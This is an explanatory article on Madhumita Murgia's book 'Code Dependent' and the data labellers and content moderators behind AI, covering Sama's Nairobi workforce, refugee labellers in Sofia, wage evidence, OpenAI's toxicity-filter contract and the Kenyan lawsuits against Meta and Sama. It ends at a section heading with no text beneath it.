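# Madhumita Murgia on data labelling workers in "Code Dependent"

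## Who is Madhumita Murgia, and what do data labellers do?

Madhumita Murgia is an Indian-British journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the Financial Times. Her first book, *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* (2024), is about people whose lives AI has changed. It opens with data labellers, who mark images, text, sound or video by hand so that a computer model can learn from them. Murgia met these workers mainly in Nairobi, at an outsourcing firm called Sama, and in Sofia, where refugees do the work at home. She argues that they gain too little from the industry they supply.

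Murgia grew up in Mumbai. Before becoming a journalist, she studied biology and clinical immunology at Oxford and then worked on HIV vaccines, according to The Week's *'Code Dependent'* (2024). After jobs at Wired and The Daily Telegraph, she joined the Financial Times in 2016, became its European technology correspondent and, in February 2023, its first AI editor. In November 2026 the paper promoted her to tech and AI news editor, overseeing its global coverage of both subjects (Roush, 2026, *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor*).

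Murgia's interest in the data trade goes back to 2014. She told Publishers Weekly that, as a young editor at Wired UK, she worked with an advertising-technology company to find out what data brokers knew about her, and the profile covered her personality as well as her shopping. By 2019 she was writing about labelling. Eponymous Pickle's blog post *Data labeling* (2019) reprints the abstract of her FT article "AI's New Workforce", which put the number of labellers in lower-income countries in the hundreds of thousands. The article quoted Leila Janah, the founder of Samasource, which later became Sama. Murgia had therefore known the firm for some years when she made it the centre of her first chapter.

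Picador published the book in Britain and Holt in the United States. It made the shortlist for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction, in 2024. Murgia described it to the Women's Prize as the stories of ordinary people in eight countries. Most of those people are not data workers, and later chapters cover deepfake pornography, facial recognition, delivery apps and an Amsterdam scheme to predict which children would become criminals.

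### Why a model needs labelled examples

Nobody can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian in every photograph, so engineers use machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in a large set of examples. Murgia explains in *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms*, an extract from the book, that one way to do this is to show a model millions of labelled examples.

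The model needs labels because a computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and nothing in the grid separates a child from the hedge behind her, so a person has to add that information. During training, the model guesses what each part of the image shows. A program compares the guess with the person's label and adjusts the model's internal numbers according to the size of the error. After enough rounds, the model's guesses come close to the labels, and they may also be right for images of streets that weren't in its training data.

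Murgia goes further, writing that AI does not learn independently and needs millions of people to power it. That fairly describes the driving and medical software in her first chapter, but it needs qualifying for chatbots. A language model gets most of its training by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which no one has to label because the text itself supplies the right answer. People then write example answers, grade the system's output and mark text it should not produce. They also prepare specialised material. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) opens with the illustration of a system meant to write autopsy reports, which depends on workers to sort and annotate examples first.

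### From dashcam footage to a trained model

Suppose a carmaker wants software that recognises pedestrians and road signs. It records footage from cars on the road and sends it to an outsourcing firm, which employs data workers and sells their work to technology companies. The carmaker includes a list of things to mark and rules for doubtful cases, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van or a face on an advertising poster. The order also sets a standard of accuracy. When carmakers entered this market in 2017, they wanted 99% or more, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and that demand drew business away from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's open marketplace for small online tasks, towards specialised labelling companies.

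The outsourcing firm divides the footage among its staff. One such worker in Murgia's book is Ian Koli, who works for Sama in Nairobi. According to Book and Film Globe's *Book Review*, Koli receives clips filmed from the driver's position and tags every visible object, including people, animals, crosswalks, trees and pieces of sky. An hour of video may take him eight hours to label.

Workers mark objects in two main ways. They can draw a box around a pedestrian, which is quick and gives the model the person's rough location, or they can trace the outline, which labels every pixel as either part of the pedestrian or part of something else. In 2018, the BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars* described Brenda, a worker at Samasource, tracing outlines with a mouse, zoomed in far enough to spot a single wrong pixel.

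A superior then checked Brenda's images and sent back any that were not good enough. Checkers can score a label by comparing it with a reference label for the same object. A common measure divides the area the two labels share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. If a worker's box and the reference box each cover 100 squares of a grid and share 80 of them, together they cover 120, and the score is 80/120, or about 0.67.

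The approved images go back to the carmaker, whose engineers train the model on most of them and test it on the rest, often with the same overlap measure, to find the cases where it fails. If the model misses pedestrians at dusk, the carmaker can order more labelled footage of streets at dusk, so the firm that labelled the first images may get new orders after the model is finished.

Data labellers handle more than driving footage. At Sama, Murgia also watched a man sort pictures of buildings into "modern", "historic" and "both" for Material Bank, a search platform for architects and designers. He paused over a Buddhist temple in Tokyo that stood behind a telegraph tower, then chose "both". Elsewhere, she writes, women in a poor district of Kolkata labelled voice clips for Amazon's Echo speaker, and displaced Syrian doctors trained software that helps to diagnose prostate cancer in Britain,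 work that requires years of professional training.

### Clients, outsourcing firms and workers

The supply chain consists of a client, an outsourcing firm and a worker. The client is the technology company that buys the labelled data; Koli's footage was used in software for Volkswagen, BMW, Tesla, Google and Uber. The worker usually deals only with the outsourcing firm. Murgia lists two kinds of outsourcing firm. Some are start-ups and specialists that sell data work: Sama, Scale AI, Appen, Hive Micro, iMerit and Mighty AI, which Uber bought. Others are long-established IT companies, such as Accenture and Wipro, that have added labelling to their other services.

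Sama practises impact sourcing, a form of outsourcing that deliberately hires poor or excluded people and presents the job as a way out of poverty. About three quarters of the workers in its Nairobi office came from the slums when the BBC visited. Humans in the Loop, the Bulgarian company in Murgia's book, has a similar aim but a different set-up. The News' *Digital lifeline for refugees in Bulgaria -- and beyond* reported that its founder, Iva Gumnishka, offers refugees work by the project, and that they need only a computer and an internet connection. Murgia told Helena Vieira of LSE Business Review that the Nairobi workers had hourly targets and limits on their breaks, while the freelancers in Sofia worked at home under much less pressure.

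Murgia writes that clients usually insist on non-disclosure agreements, which forbid workers to contact them directly or name them in public. Many workers do not know who the client is or what kind of system their labels will train. In 2025, a former labeller could not name her old employer to AFP because of an agreement she had signed. This secrecy makes the trade hard to study and makes it harder for workers to find out what their labels are worth.

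Estimates of the industry's size vary with what they include. Murgia gives a forecast of $17bn by 2030, which probably comes from the market-research company Grand View Research. According to Privacy International's *Hidden industry of low-paid workers fuels "AI"*, the company valued data collection and labelling worldwide at $2.22bn in 2022 and expected that to reach $17.1bn by 2030. Oxford Economics' *Impact of Data Annotation* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, puts the US market alone at between $2.7bn and $5.0bn in 2024.

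The most recent figures are for Mercor, an American firm that supplies training data and tests of models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the company took in $614m in the first half of 2026 and was earning at a rate of $2bn a year by June. That annual rate nearly equals Grand View's figure for the whole world in 2022. Although the categories do not match exactly, the forecast of $17bn by 2030 no longer looks bold.

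### Labelling and content moderation

Content moderation is a different job from data labelling. Moderators review what users post on a platform and remove what breaks its rules, whereas a labeller's work goes into a training set, and the person who posted an image may never learn that it was labelled.

People confuse data labelling with content moderation because the same firms, and often the same workers, do both. Sama has done both in Nairobi. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency, counts labelling, transcription and moderation as "data work". The jobs can also overlap in a single task. A company that wants software to detect violent posts needs labelled examples of violence, and whoever labels them has to look at what a moderator looks at. The Earthbound Report's *Book review* (2026) describes the Facebook work in Murgia's first chapter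 as tagging abuse so that a computer could learn to recognise it. The distinction matters for any claim about harm, because looking at traffic for eight hours is very different from looking at child abuse for eight hours.

### How Murgia reported the chapter

Murgia spoke to dozens of data workers over two years. She told Vieira that she went to Nairobi and Sofia and also interviewed workers in Argentina. In *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour In Artificial Intelligence* (Iyer, 2024), she spoke of visiting companies in Kenya, Bulgaria and Argentina. She found few companies that would let her meet their workers without much interference, so those she visited were presumably among the more open, and conditions at firms that refused may be worse.

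Murgia's main academic guide was Milagros Miceli, an Argentine sociologist in Berlin who studies data work by spending time with the people who do it. Miceli told Murgia that when she began, she could find nothing about who these workers were or what their days were like. Miceli also reached Sofia before Murgia did. In *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’*, Miceli (2025) recalls meeting Fatma, a 21-year-old refugee from Aleppo, there in June 2019. Murgia did her own interviews but also relied on Miceli to interpret her findings, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two people working independently.

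Marie Oldfield makes the sharpest criticism of Murgia's method. In *Book review*, Oldfield (2024) objects that Murgia sets out no clear methodology, does not justify her choice of subjects and makes technical errors about machine learning. The point about selection is sound, because Murgia told the Women's Prize that she had "unconsciously chosen" people from marginalised or minority groups, and a sample like that can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Oldfield is less convincing when she treats Murgia's description of large halls where non-technical people classify images as a sign that Murgia does not know how algorithms are designed. The BBC found more than 1,000 people doing this work in one Nairobi building six years before the book came out.

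Murgia told Esquire's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024) that she submitted her manuscript two months after ChatGPT came out, which would be about the end of January 2023. She added material on generative AI, and the published book covers ChatGPT, but she probably did most of her reporting on labellers when they typically worked on driving footage and photographs.

Murgia could not cover the market for highly paid experts that grew up after her book. Mercor, founded in 2023, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4m a day by August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Many of them were white-collar professionals teaching models to do their own jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour that October. Murgia's book does include expert labellers,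 but they were Syrian doctors, refugees with few other choices. Her description of data workers as people with almost no bargaining power therefore fits a smaller part of the trade than it did when she wrote.

The older kind of work still exists. A reporter for 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* mentioned an interview with a data labeller to an Uber driver in Nairobi, who replied that she did data labelling too.

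## What did she find about pay and working conditions, and do other studies agree?

Murgia found that labelling had given most of the people she met a steadier income but very little say over their work. Researchers who later studied Sama agree that workers had little say. They also found unpaid overtime, contracts as short as a week and base pay of about a dollar an hour, far below the $2.50 to $3 that Murgia quotes for Kenya.

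### Nairobi

Sama hired many of its labellers from Kibera, Nairobi's largest slum, including Koli and another worker in the book, Benja. Murgia told Vieira that almost everyone she met there had come from manual work. Some had sold chicken patties on the street, and others had done domestic or construction work. Many had left education after school because they could not pay for university.

The new wage let some families put their children through school or move to a better home, even if it was still in Kibera. Murgia called it a decent salary in Kenyan terms and told Iyer that the workers received a living wage, were not mistreated and did not work in a toxic environment. The BBC had heard similar accounts in 2018 from workers such as Idris Abdi, 25, who had moved out of the slum and said the job had changed "my everything".

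Murgia criticizes the control imposed on workers. She told Vieira that they had hourly targets and limited breaks, and were not allowed to raise issues. According to Murgia, Meta was among the clients that required non-disclosure agreements at Sama, and workers may not know what people in other countries earn for the same job.

Sama already had targets in 2018, when staff told the BBC that pressure to meet them led to fewer breaks. Screens around the office displayed the names of the fastest and most accurate labellers, and shopping vouchers were the most popular perk. The reporter saw people crouching over their desks for hours without proper ergonomic support, and the company promised to work on providing it.

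Not every recruit came from manual work. Joan, a former Sama labeller who lives in Kibera, had trained in business administration and was working at a school. In BehanBox's *Data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026), she recalls that her sister, who already worked at Sama, told her about an open office, friendly colleagues, eight-hour days and work on self-driving cars. Joan resigned from the school and applied.

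### Sofia and Argentina

Most of the freelancers Murgia met in Sofia were women who had fled wars in the Middle East. She told Vieira she found their work "a very uplifting job" because they could support their families while working from home.

Her main example is Hiba, an Iraqi refugee whose name Vieira spells Heba. According to The Wire, Hiba labels pictures of roads, pedestrians, kitchens and living rooms. Humans in the Loop pays her the equivalent of 60 cents an image and at least four euros an hour, well above the rate in Nairobi. She has taught her family to label too. The Week reports that together they earn $600 to $1,200 a month but spend about $1,600, and that they make up the difference by helping to run a beauty salon. At $4 an hour, earning $1,200 takes 300 hours of work, more than one full-time job.

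Hiba also lost the flexibility that Murgia admired. She liked to work in the evenings, but a new shift system stopped her from working at night. She thought this was unfair and complained directly to the client. The platform suspended her for a month for making contact, a heavy penalty for a woman supporting her husband and three children.

Murgia's findings on labellers rest mainly on Nairobi and Sofia, and she reports much less about labelling in Argentina. She told Iyer that the companies she visited there, as in Kenya and Bulgaria, hired people from poorer backgrounds, but in her interviews she gives no Argentine wage and no worker's story comparable to Hiba's. The Argentine case that reviewers describe is a government system for predicting which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. The Earthbound Report names Microsoft as the company behind it.

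### What labellers earned

Murgia's pay figures vary from one interview to another, so it helps to compare them with figures from inside Sama. The best of these are in *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), which draws on a worker's payslip and the company's own estimate of a living wage. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that scores employers on working conditions, gives Sama's later minimum salary.

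The hourly rates in the table are monthly pay divided by 195 hours. This equals a 45-hour week, which Sama's staff worked in 2023, not counting breaks.

| Source and year | Place | Figure as reported | US$ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, 2018 | Sama, Nairobi | About $9 for an eight-hour day | 1.13 |
| Muldoon and colleagues, for 2022 | Kenya, Sama's own living-wage estimate | 27,469 shillings ($201) a month | 1.03 |
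| Muldoon and colleagues, 2023 | Sama, Kenya, one payslip, base pay | 23,805 shillings ($173) a month | 0.89 |
| Murgia to Esquire, 2024 | Labelling for Tesla, which Sama did in Kenya | $2.50 an hour | 2.50 |
| Murgia to Vieira, 2024 | Nairobi | About $3 an hour | 3.00 |
| Murgia to Vieira, 2024 | Sofia | $4 an hour | 4.00 |
| Murgia to Iyer, 2024 | Industry at large | $4 an hour | 4.00 |
| Fairwork, 2025 | Sama, Kenya, lowest salary | 30,805 shillings ($238) a month | 1.22 |

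None of these figures is clearly labelled as before or after tax. In Rev's *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, workers on Sama's contracts for Meta and OpenAI said they earned $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax.

The figures from inside Sama cluster around a dollar an hour, and Murgia's are two to three times as high. A full-time labeller on $2.50 an hour would have earned about $490 a month, but the payslip shows $173. A shorter working week would not explain the difference, because even at 40 hours a week $173 a month is only a dollar an hour. Bonuses don't seem large enough to explain it either. A senior manager told Muldoon and colleagues that all staff reached the living wage once the company counted bonuses and benefits, but that living wage was only $201 a month. Murgia's hourly figures for Kenya are probably too high, at least for entry-level staff, and if so she made Sama look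 more generous than it was.

Her statement that workers received a living wage holds up better, though its accuracy depends on the date. Sama estimated a living wage using the Anker method, which counts what a worker and family need for food, housing, schooling, health care and other essentials, plus something for emergencies. The pay on the 2023 payslip was 13% below Sama's estimate. But Sama had raised that estimate by 14.3% in 2022 because prices were climbing, which implies an earlier figure of about 24,000 shillings, almost exactly the pay on the payslip. Murgia did most of her reporting before 2023, so the wage may well have met Sama's standard when she visited and then fallen behind.

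That standard was low. Fairwork found in 2025 that Sama left out workers' dependants when it estimated food costs, although food is usually the largest expense in a poor household. Even the raised minimum of 30,805 shillings was below independent estimates that include dependants.

### The study of three Sama centres

Muldoon and his co-authors did their fieldwork for Fairwork in April and May 2023, at two Sama centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, northern Uganda. Sama had volunteered for the study. The team watched people at work and held 46 interviews with workers and managers, each lasting 45 to 75 minutes. Sama arranged most of these and invited some participants personally. The researchers also found current and former employees without the company's help and kept their identities from management. Because Sama largely chose the sample, the results should favour the company, which makes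 the actual findings more striking.

Labellers worked from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with 20 minutes for tea and 40 for lunch, and many travelled an hour or two to get to work. Software recorded whether each person was "productive", "idle" or "out of focus", meaning on another website. Labellers who missed the day's target might have to stay an extra hour without pay, and those who fell behind over the week might have to work an unpaid Saturday shift of five or six hours. Those whose scores stayed poor could lose their jobs within six weeks.

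Short contracts made it hard for workers to resist the targets. Managers told Muldoon and colleagues that most employees were probably on yearly contracts, but most of the workers reported contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of only a week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench" to wait without pay for another, sometimes for months. Sama employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in East Africa. Managers estimated that about 1,000 people were on the bench at any time, with 2,000 more already trained and some 40,000 applications on file, so Sama could replace almost anyone who complained.

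The accounts from women conflict most sharply with Sama's reputation. In 2018 the BBC praised its maternity leave of up to 90 days and its room for nursing mothers. Five years later, workers said managers benched pregnant women shortly before their due dates to avoid paying for that leave. Interviewees also said male managers offered women jobs in return for sex. The study did not measure how often this happened, but workers at more than one centre called it common.

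Murgia's statement that Sama's workers were not mistreated is hard to reconcile with these accounts. Her book agrees with them more than her interviews do. In the published extract, she describes Sama's workers as having "no stable employment" and compares the precariousness of data workers with that of factory workers.

Her favourable findings also have support, some of it stronger than her own evidence. Muldoon and colleagues cite a randomised trial that researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from 2017 to 2020. People who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average over the three years than those who did not. Sama advertised a much larger gain, saying that earnings rose to 3.6 times their previous level. Its before-and-after comparison includes every later rise in income, even what people would have earned from other jobs. The trial's comparison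 group removes most of that effect, so 40% is the better estimate of what Sama added.

Some workers in the study had paid off debts, bought small assets or gone back to education. Others borrowed at high interest to get through the month. People who had worked for similar firms nearby generally thought Sama was one of the better employers, and a senior manager said its wages were 10% to 15% above the market rate.

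Murgia's account makes it seem clearer than it is who got these jobs. Sama reported in early 2023 that 70% of the people its Nairobi office hired under its social programme had lived on less than $1.90 a day, and that 59% came from slums or other poor neighbourhoods. Yet 30 of the 46 interviewees had degrees. That number includes managers, but supervisors in Gulu said they now hired only graduates for labelling, because graduates learned the work faster. The former street sellers and builders Murgia describes were typical of the people Sama aimed to hire, but not of all its workers.

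### Fairwork's scores in 2023 and 2025

Fairwork marks companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama scored zero in August 2023. By December its score had risen to five, after it agreed to pay all labellers its living wage before bonuses, make 12-month contracts standard, end unpaid overtime and stop using screen-monitoring software.

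The 2025 assessment gave Sama a score of three. This time Sama refused the researchers access to its sites and did not approve a survey of all staff, so Fairwork recruited 32 current or recent workers through unions, worker organisations and a public call on social media. People who answer such a call may have more complaints than their colleagues, which is the opposite of the bias in 2023. Workers in both samples still gave similar accounts of unpaid overtime, benching and fear of speaking up. However, Fairwork did both studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

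Sama kept one point each for paying at least the minimum wage, providing safe conditions and giving decent contracts. It lost the points for a living wage and for paid leave, since its sick leave and health insurance did not cover casual workers. It again scored nothing for management or representation. The drop from five to three does not show that conditions got worse, because in 2023 Fairwork gave points for promises, while in 2025 it counted only those Sama had put into practice. It could not confirm seven of the 24 promised changes, but it thought some conditions had improved.

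Contracts now generally lasted as long as the project, although Sama still offered no permanent jobs, even to people who had worked there for several years. One labeller, whom Fairwork calls Faith, was on six-month contracts with no guarantee of renewal. After a shift, she said, "you feel like your brain has been locked in a tiny container". Another, called Michael, had recently received a raise but was still borrowing money to meet his needs.

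During the assessment, Sama made or promised 22 further changes. It raised its lowest Kenyan salary by about 2%, counted compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time, and began setting targets automatically from a team's average performance. For five months after returning from leave, new mothers would not have to work nights. Sama also adopted a policy allowing workers to join a union, but it recognised no union, and workers told Fairwork they feared losing their jobs if they organised.

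### Oldfield's objections

This evidence weakens Oldfield's charge that Murgia cherry-picked her stories about Sama. A reporter who chose cases to make the company look bad is unlikely to have said that it paid a living wage and mistreated no one, and the studies with larger samples reached harsher conclusions than Murgia did. They cannot show whether she cherry-picked in Sofia, where Hiba had a different employer and different working arrangements. Oldfield's complaint that Murgia sets out no method still stands, since later research by other people cannot supply one.

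Oldfield also objects that Murgia calls wages low without context. This is wrong about Hiba, because Murgia reports both her family's income and its spending. The objection is stronger for the workers in Nairobi. Murgia describes what their wage bought, but her hourly figures differ from each other and from the payslip, and comparing them with Sama's own living-wage estimate would have exposed the problem.

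The technical criticisms are harder to assess because Oldfield gives few details, but even if correct, they would not change what Koli or Hiba earned. She says that Murgia never defines "algorithm", misinterprets the term "clean data set" and describes machine-learning models incorrectly, but does not give a correct description. The short account of machine learning in Murgia's extract is simple but sound. Oldfield is right that poor data is not always the cause of a biased system. Murgia made much the same point to Iyer, saying that facial recognition still made more errors on women and darker-skinned people after researchers tried to balance the training data, and that engineers' choices matter too.

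## What happened to workers who handled violent and sexual material, at OpenAI's contractor and elsewhere?

*Code Dependent* gives a much darker account of content moderators than of labellers. According to The Earthbound Report's summary, Meta recruited young Kenyans for a "job in AI", and they learned on their first day that they would be watching child abuse and violence on Facebook. They had too few breaks and no mental health support. Those who tried to form a union lost their jobs, and the whole operation later closed.

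A later chapter, "Your Rights", covers the lawyers who took up such cases. One is Cori Crider, then a director of Foxglove, a legal non-profit in London. The blog One Percent Rule also highlights Mercy Mutemi, the Kenyan lawyer who represents the moderators in court.

Murgia visited labellers in Nairobi, but she reported on moderators with David Pilling, in a 2023 Financial Times feature that the NZ Herald reprinted. Pilling worked from Nairobi and Murgia from London, so he probably did most of the face-to-face interviews. Their feature is more exact than the reviewer's summary. Sama hired the moderators, recruiting in at least five African countries besides Kenya. It also employed counsellors, although Crider and Sama disagree about how well qualified they were.

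Billy Perrigo of TIME first reported the best-known case, OpenAI's, in January 2023, at about the time Murgia submitted her manuscript.

### How OpenAI built its filter

OpenAI's earlier language model, GPT-3, had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much text by hand. Perrigo (2023) explains in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI therefore decided to train a second model to recognise toxic text. Facebook had already built similar detectors for hate speech.

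The detector needed labelled examples, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide and torture in detail. About three dozen workers in Nairobi read and labelled the passages in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

A detector of this kind learns from labels much as driving software does, but it gives each passage a score between 0 and 1 for each category. If a worker has labelled a passage as violent, the correct score for violence is 1. The developers then choose the score at which the filter blocks a passage. A cut-off of 0.9 blocks only the clearest cases, while a cut-off of 0.3 catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless text, such as advice for victims.

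OpenAI confirmed that Sama's work contributed to a detector in ChatGPT that could stop toxic answers before users saw them. The company said the work also helped it remove toxic passages from training data.

Some passages did not fit the categories. In March 2022 one worker read an explicit story that began with a rape and later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the document that Perrigo saw contains no answer.

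### Pay, targets and counselling

Perrigo's figures are well supported because he saw payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax and up to $1.44 if they met every target. The senior workers who checked their labels could earn up to $2. Junior labellers received a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, close to Sama's pay for ordinary labelling, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material.

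Sama replied that workers on the project could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. That is a fair explanation of the gap between the two rates, but the lowest pay was still close to the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, then $1.52 an hour.

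The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. At $12.50 an hour, that would buy about 16,000 hours of work, or 49 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 people. This was a very small expense for OpenAI, which was discussing a valuation of $29bn by the time Perrigo's article came out.

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, and some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. Sama said the number was 70, or about one every eight minutes. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

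All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Perrigo recalls in Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023) that he did not see at first how text could traumatise people the way videos do. A source explained that the material "seeps into your brain" after weeks of daily reading.

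Sama offered sessions with "wellness" counsellors, but all four employees said these were unhelpful and were rare because of pressure to keep working. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said the claim about group sessions was incorrect and that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama limited workers' exposure to explicit content, offered them one-to-one counselling and let them refuse any task without penalty.

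Four people out of about 36 are too few to show how common the harm was, but their accounts show that OpenAI's understanding of the arrangements differed from what some workers experienced. Neither company has published records that would settle the matter.

### Why the work ended early

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. Sama delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some under "C4", OpenAI's code for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in the United States.

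Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the pilot began, that staff in East Africa had raised concerns, and that it had dismissed the people who failed to vet the request. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images and had not opened the images in question, so it could not confirm what they showed.

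Four employees told Perrigo that their managers had given them a different reason. On 14 February TIME published his investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, and clients were starting to worry about being linked with the firm. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing supports the employees' account but does not rule out Sama's, since both events happened that month and either could have ended the work.

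The cancellation spared the labellers further exposure to the material, but most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". OpenAI later put the value of the contracts at about $150,000.

Perrigo told Columbia Journalism Review that OpenAI was right to protect users with the filter, but that he objected to how Sama had handled the work.

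### The Facebook moderators

Sama was already labelling data for Meta in 2019, when Meta asked it to moderate Facebook posts in African languages. Sama had never moderated content before. It told Pilling and Murgia that its Nairobi team wanted the contract because the work might otherwise have gone to the Philippines, where moderators would have known less about African languages and cultures.

Trevin Brownie, a South African whom Sama recruited that year, had to judge a new video about every 55 seconds. Moderators worked nine-hour shifts with an hour's break, which at that pace means more than 500 videos a shift. They alternated two weeks of days with two weeks of nights. Brownie estimates that he has seen more than 1,000 beheadings. Meta said it set no quotas and did not press reviewers to make hasty decisions.

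Recruits from outside Kenya earned about 60,000 shillings a month, or $2.20 an hour after tax. That was more than the OpenAI labellers took home, and Sama compared it with the salary of a Kenyan paramedic or graduate teacher. Crider called the pay "a pittance" for watching murder and child abuse. She said that police officers who investigate child abuse images, unlike the moderators, have psychiatrists to help them and strict limits on how much they see. She also said that Sama's counsellors were not qualified to treat trauma and that they suggested deep breathing and finger painting. Sama said the counsellors all had professional Kenyan qualifications.

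Daniel Motaung, another South African, was the first to sue. He flew to Nairobi in March 2019 believing that Samasource had hired him as an IT administrator, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He tried to organise a union and lost his job. He says Sama dismissed him for organising, while Sama says he broke its code of conduct and that recruits knew what the job involved. His suit, filed on 10 May 2022, accuses Sama and Meta of human trafficking, alleging that they used deceptive job adverts to bring people to Kenya for harmful work.

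In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation. New Internationalist reported that 270 moderators lost their jobs and that 184 of them sued Sama and Meta that March, alleging unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring and inadequate psychological support. Later accounts put the number of claimants at 185.

### The trauma diagnoses

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which people relive a frightening experience through flashbacks or nightmares and avoid whatever reminds them of it. Motaung was diagnosed with PTSD while helping Perrigo with the Facebook story. The Signals Network, a group that protects whistleblowers, put him in touch with a therapist. He later told Ding that until then he had not known he needed such help, and could not have paid for it.

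The larger set of diagnoses came from the group lawsuit. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 claimants who had volunteered. He diagnosed PTSD in all of them and classed about four in five cases as severe. The court received his reports in December 2024. Some later articles, such as IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, mistakenly give the number of people assessed ("more than 140") as the number suing.

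Kanyanya made these assessments for a lawsuit, the people he assessed stood to gain from a diagnosis, and he had no comparison group. But selection alone cannot explain the result. If his diagnoses are sound, at least 144 of the 270 moderators (53%) had PTSD, even if everyone he did not assess was healthy.

It is harder to be sure that the job caused all of the harm. Fasica Gebrekidan, one of the moderators in the Financial Times feature, had fled Ethiopia's civil war shortly before Sama hired her, and she then saw dismembered bodies on her screen every day. The effects of war and work are difficult to separate in a case like hers, though Kanyanya blamed the job. Unpaid rent and the threat of expulsion from Kenya after the dismissals may have made things worse. Motaung thinks most moderators, but not all, suffer trauma, and he would give the graphic material to those who tolerate it best.

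### The court cases

Meta has mainly argued that Kenyan courts had no power to try a foreign company and that it "was not and has never been" Motaung's employer. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, his lawyers answered that Sama acted as Meta's agent. Sama's moderators used Facebook's internal systems, and Meta's software tracked their screen time. Kauna Malgwi, a Nigerian moderator, said she logged in every morning to a Meta page that thanked her for protecting "the Meta community".

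Courts have ruled several times that Meta can be sued in Kenya, so news accounts give different dates for the ruling. The table lists the cases, including one that is about Facebook's part in Ethiopia's civil war, not working conditions.

| Claimants | Filed | Main complaint | Rulings that the case can proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung | May 2022 | Deceptive recruitment, dismissal, harm to mental health | February 2023; upheld on appeal, September 2024 |
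| Abrham Meareg and others | December 2022 | Facebook spread incitement in Ethiopia | April 2025 |
| 184 former moderators, later 185 | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring, harm to mental health | 20 April 2023; upheld on appeal, September 2024 |
| 30 former moderators | 2026 | Trauma, abuse and intimidation | None known |

A headline that Mutemi discussed in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Outsourced But Not Out Of Mind* adds to the confusion by merging two of the cases into the claim that Meta can be sued in Kenya for both human trafficking and "algorithmic amplification of harm".

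These rulings decide only that Kenyan courts may hear the claims, not that Meta employed or harmed the moderators. Sama said in 2023 that it was "pleased to be in mediation" with the 184, but the talks broke down that October. It has since said that the court asked both sides not to discuss the case with the media. None of the cases is known to have reached a final judgment. Facebook settled a similar claim by American moderators for $52m in 2020.

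The 30 newest claimants want 3.6bn shillings, which is about $28m, or more than $900,000 each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them, identified in the case as MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing anyone who did not obey. Whether Meta shares responsibility has become more important to all the moderators now that Sama is in liquidation. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, calls for compensation and for investigations of the companies involved (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

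The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana after the lawsuits, and that conditions there were worse. Motaung calls this "country hopping" and believes Meta does it to weaken the workers' movement. A victory in Nairobi might change little for current moderators, since a Kenyan judgment would not bind Ghanaian courts.

### Who labels data for OpenAI now?

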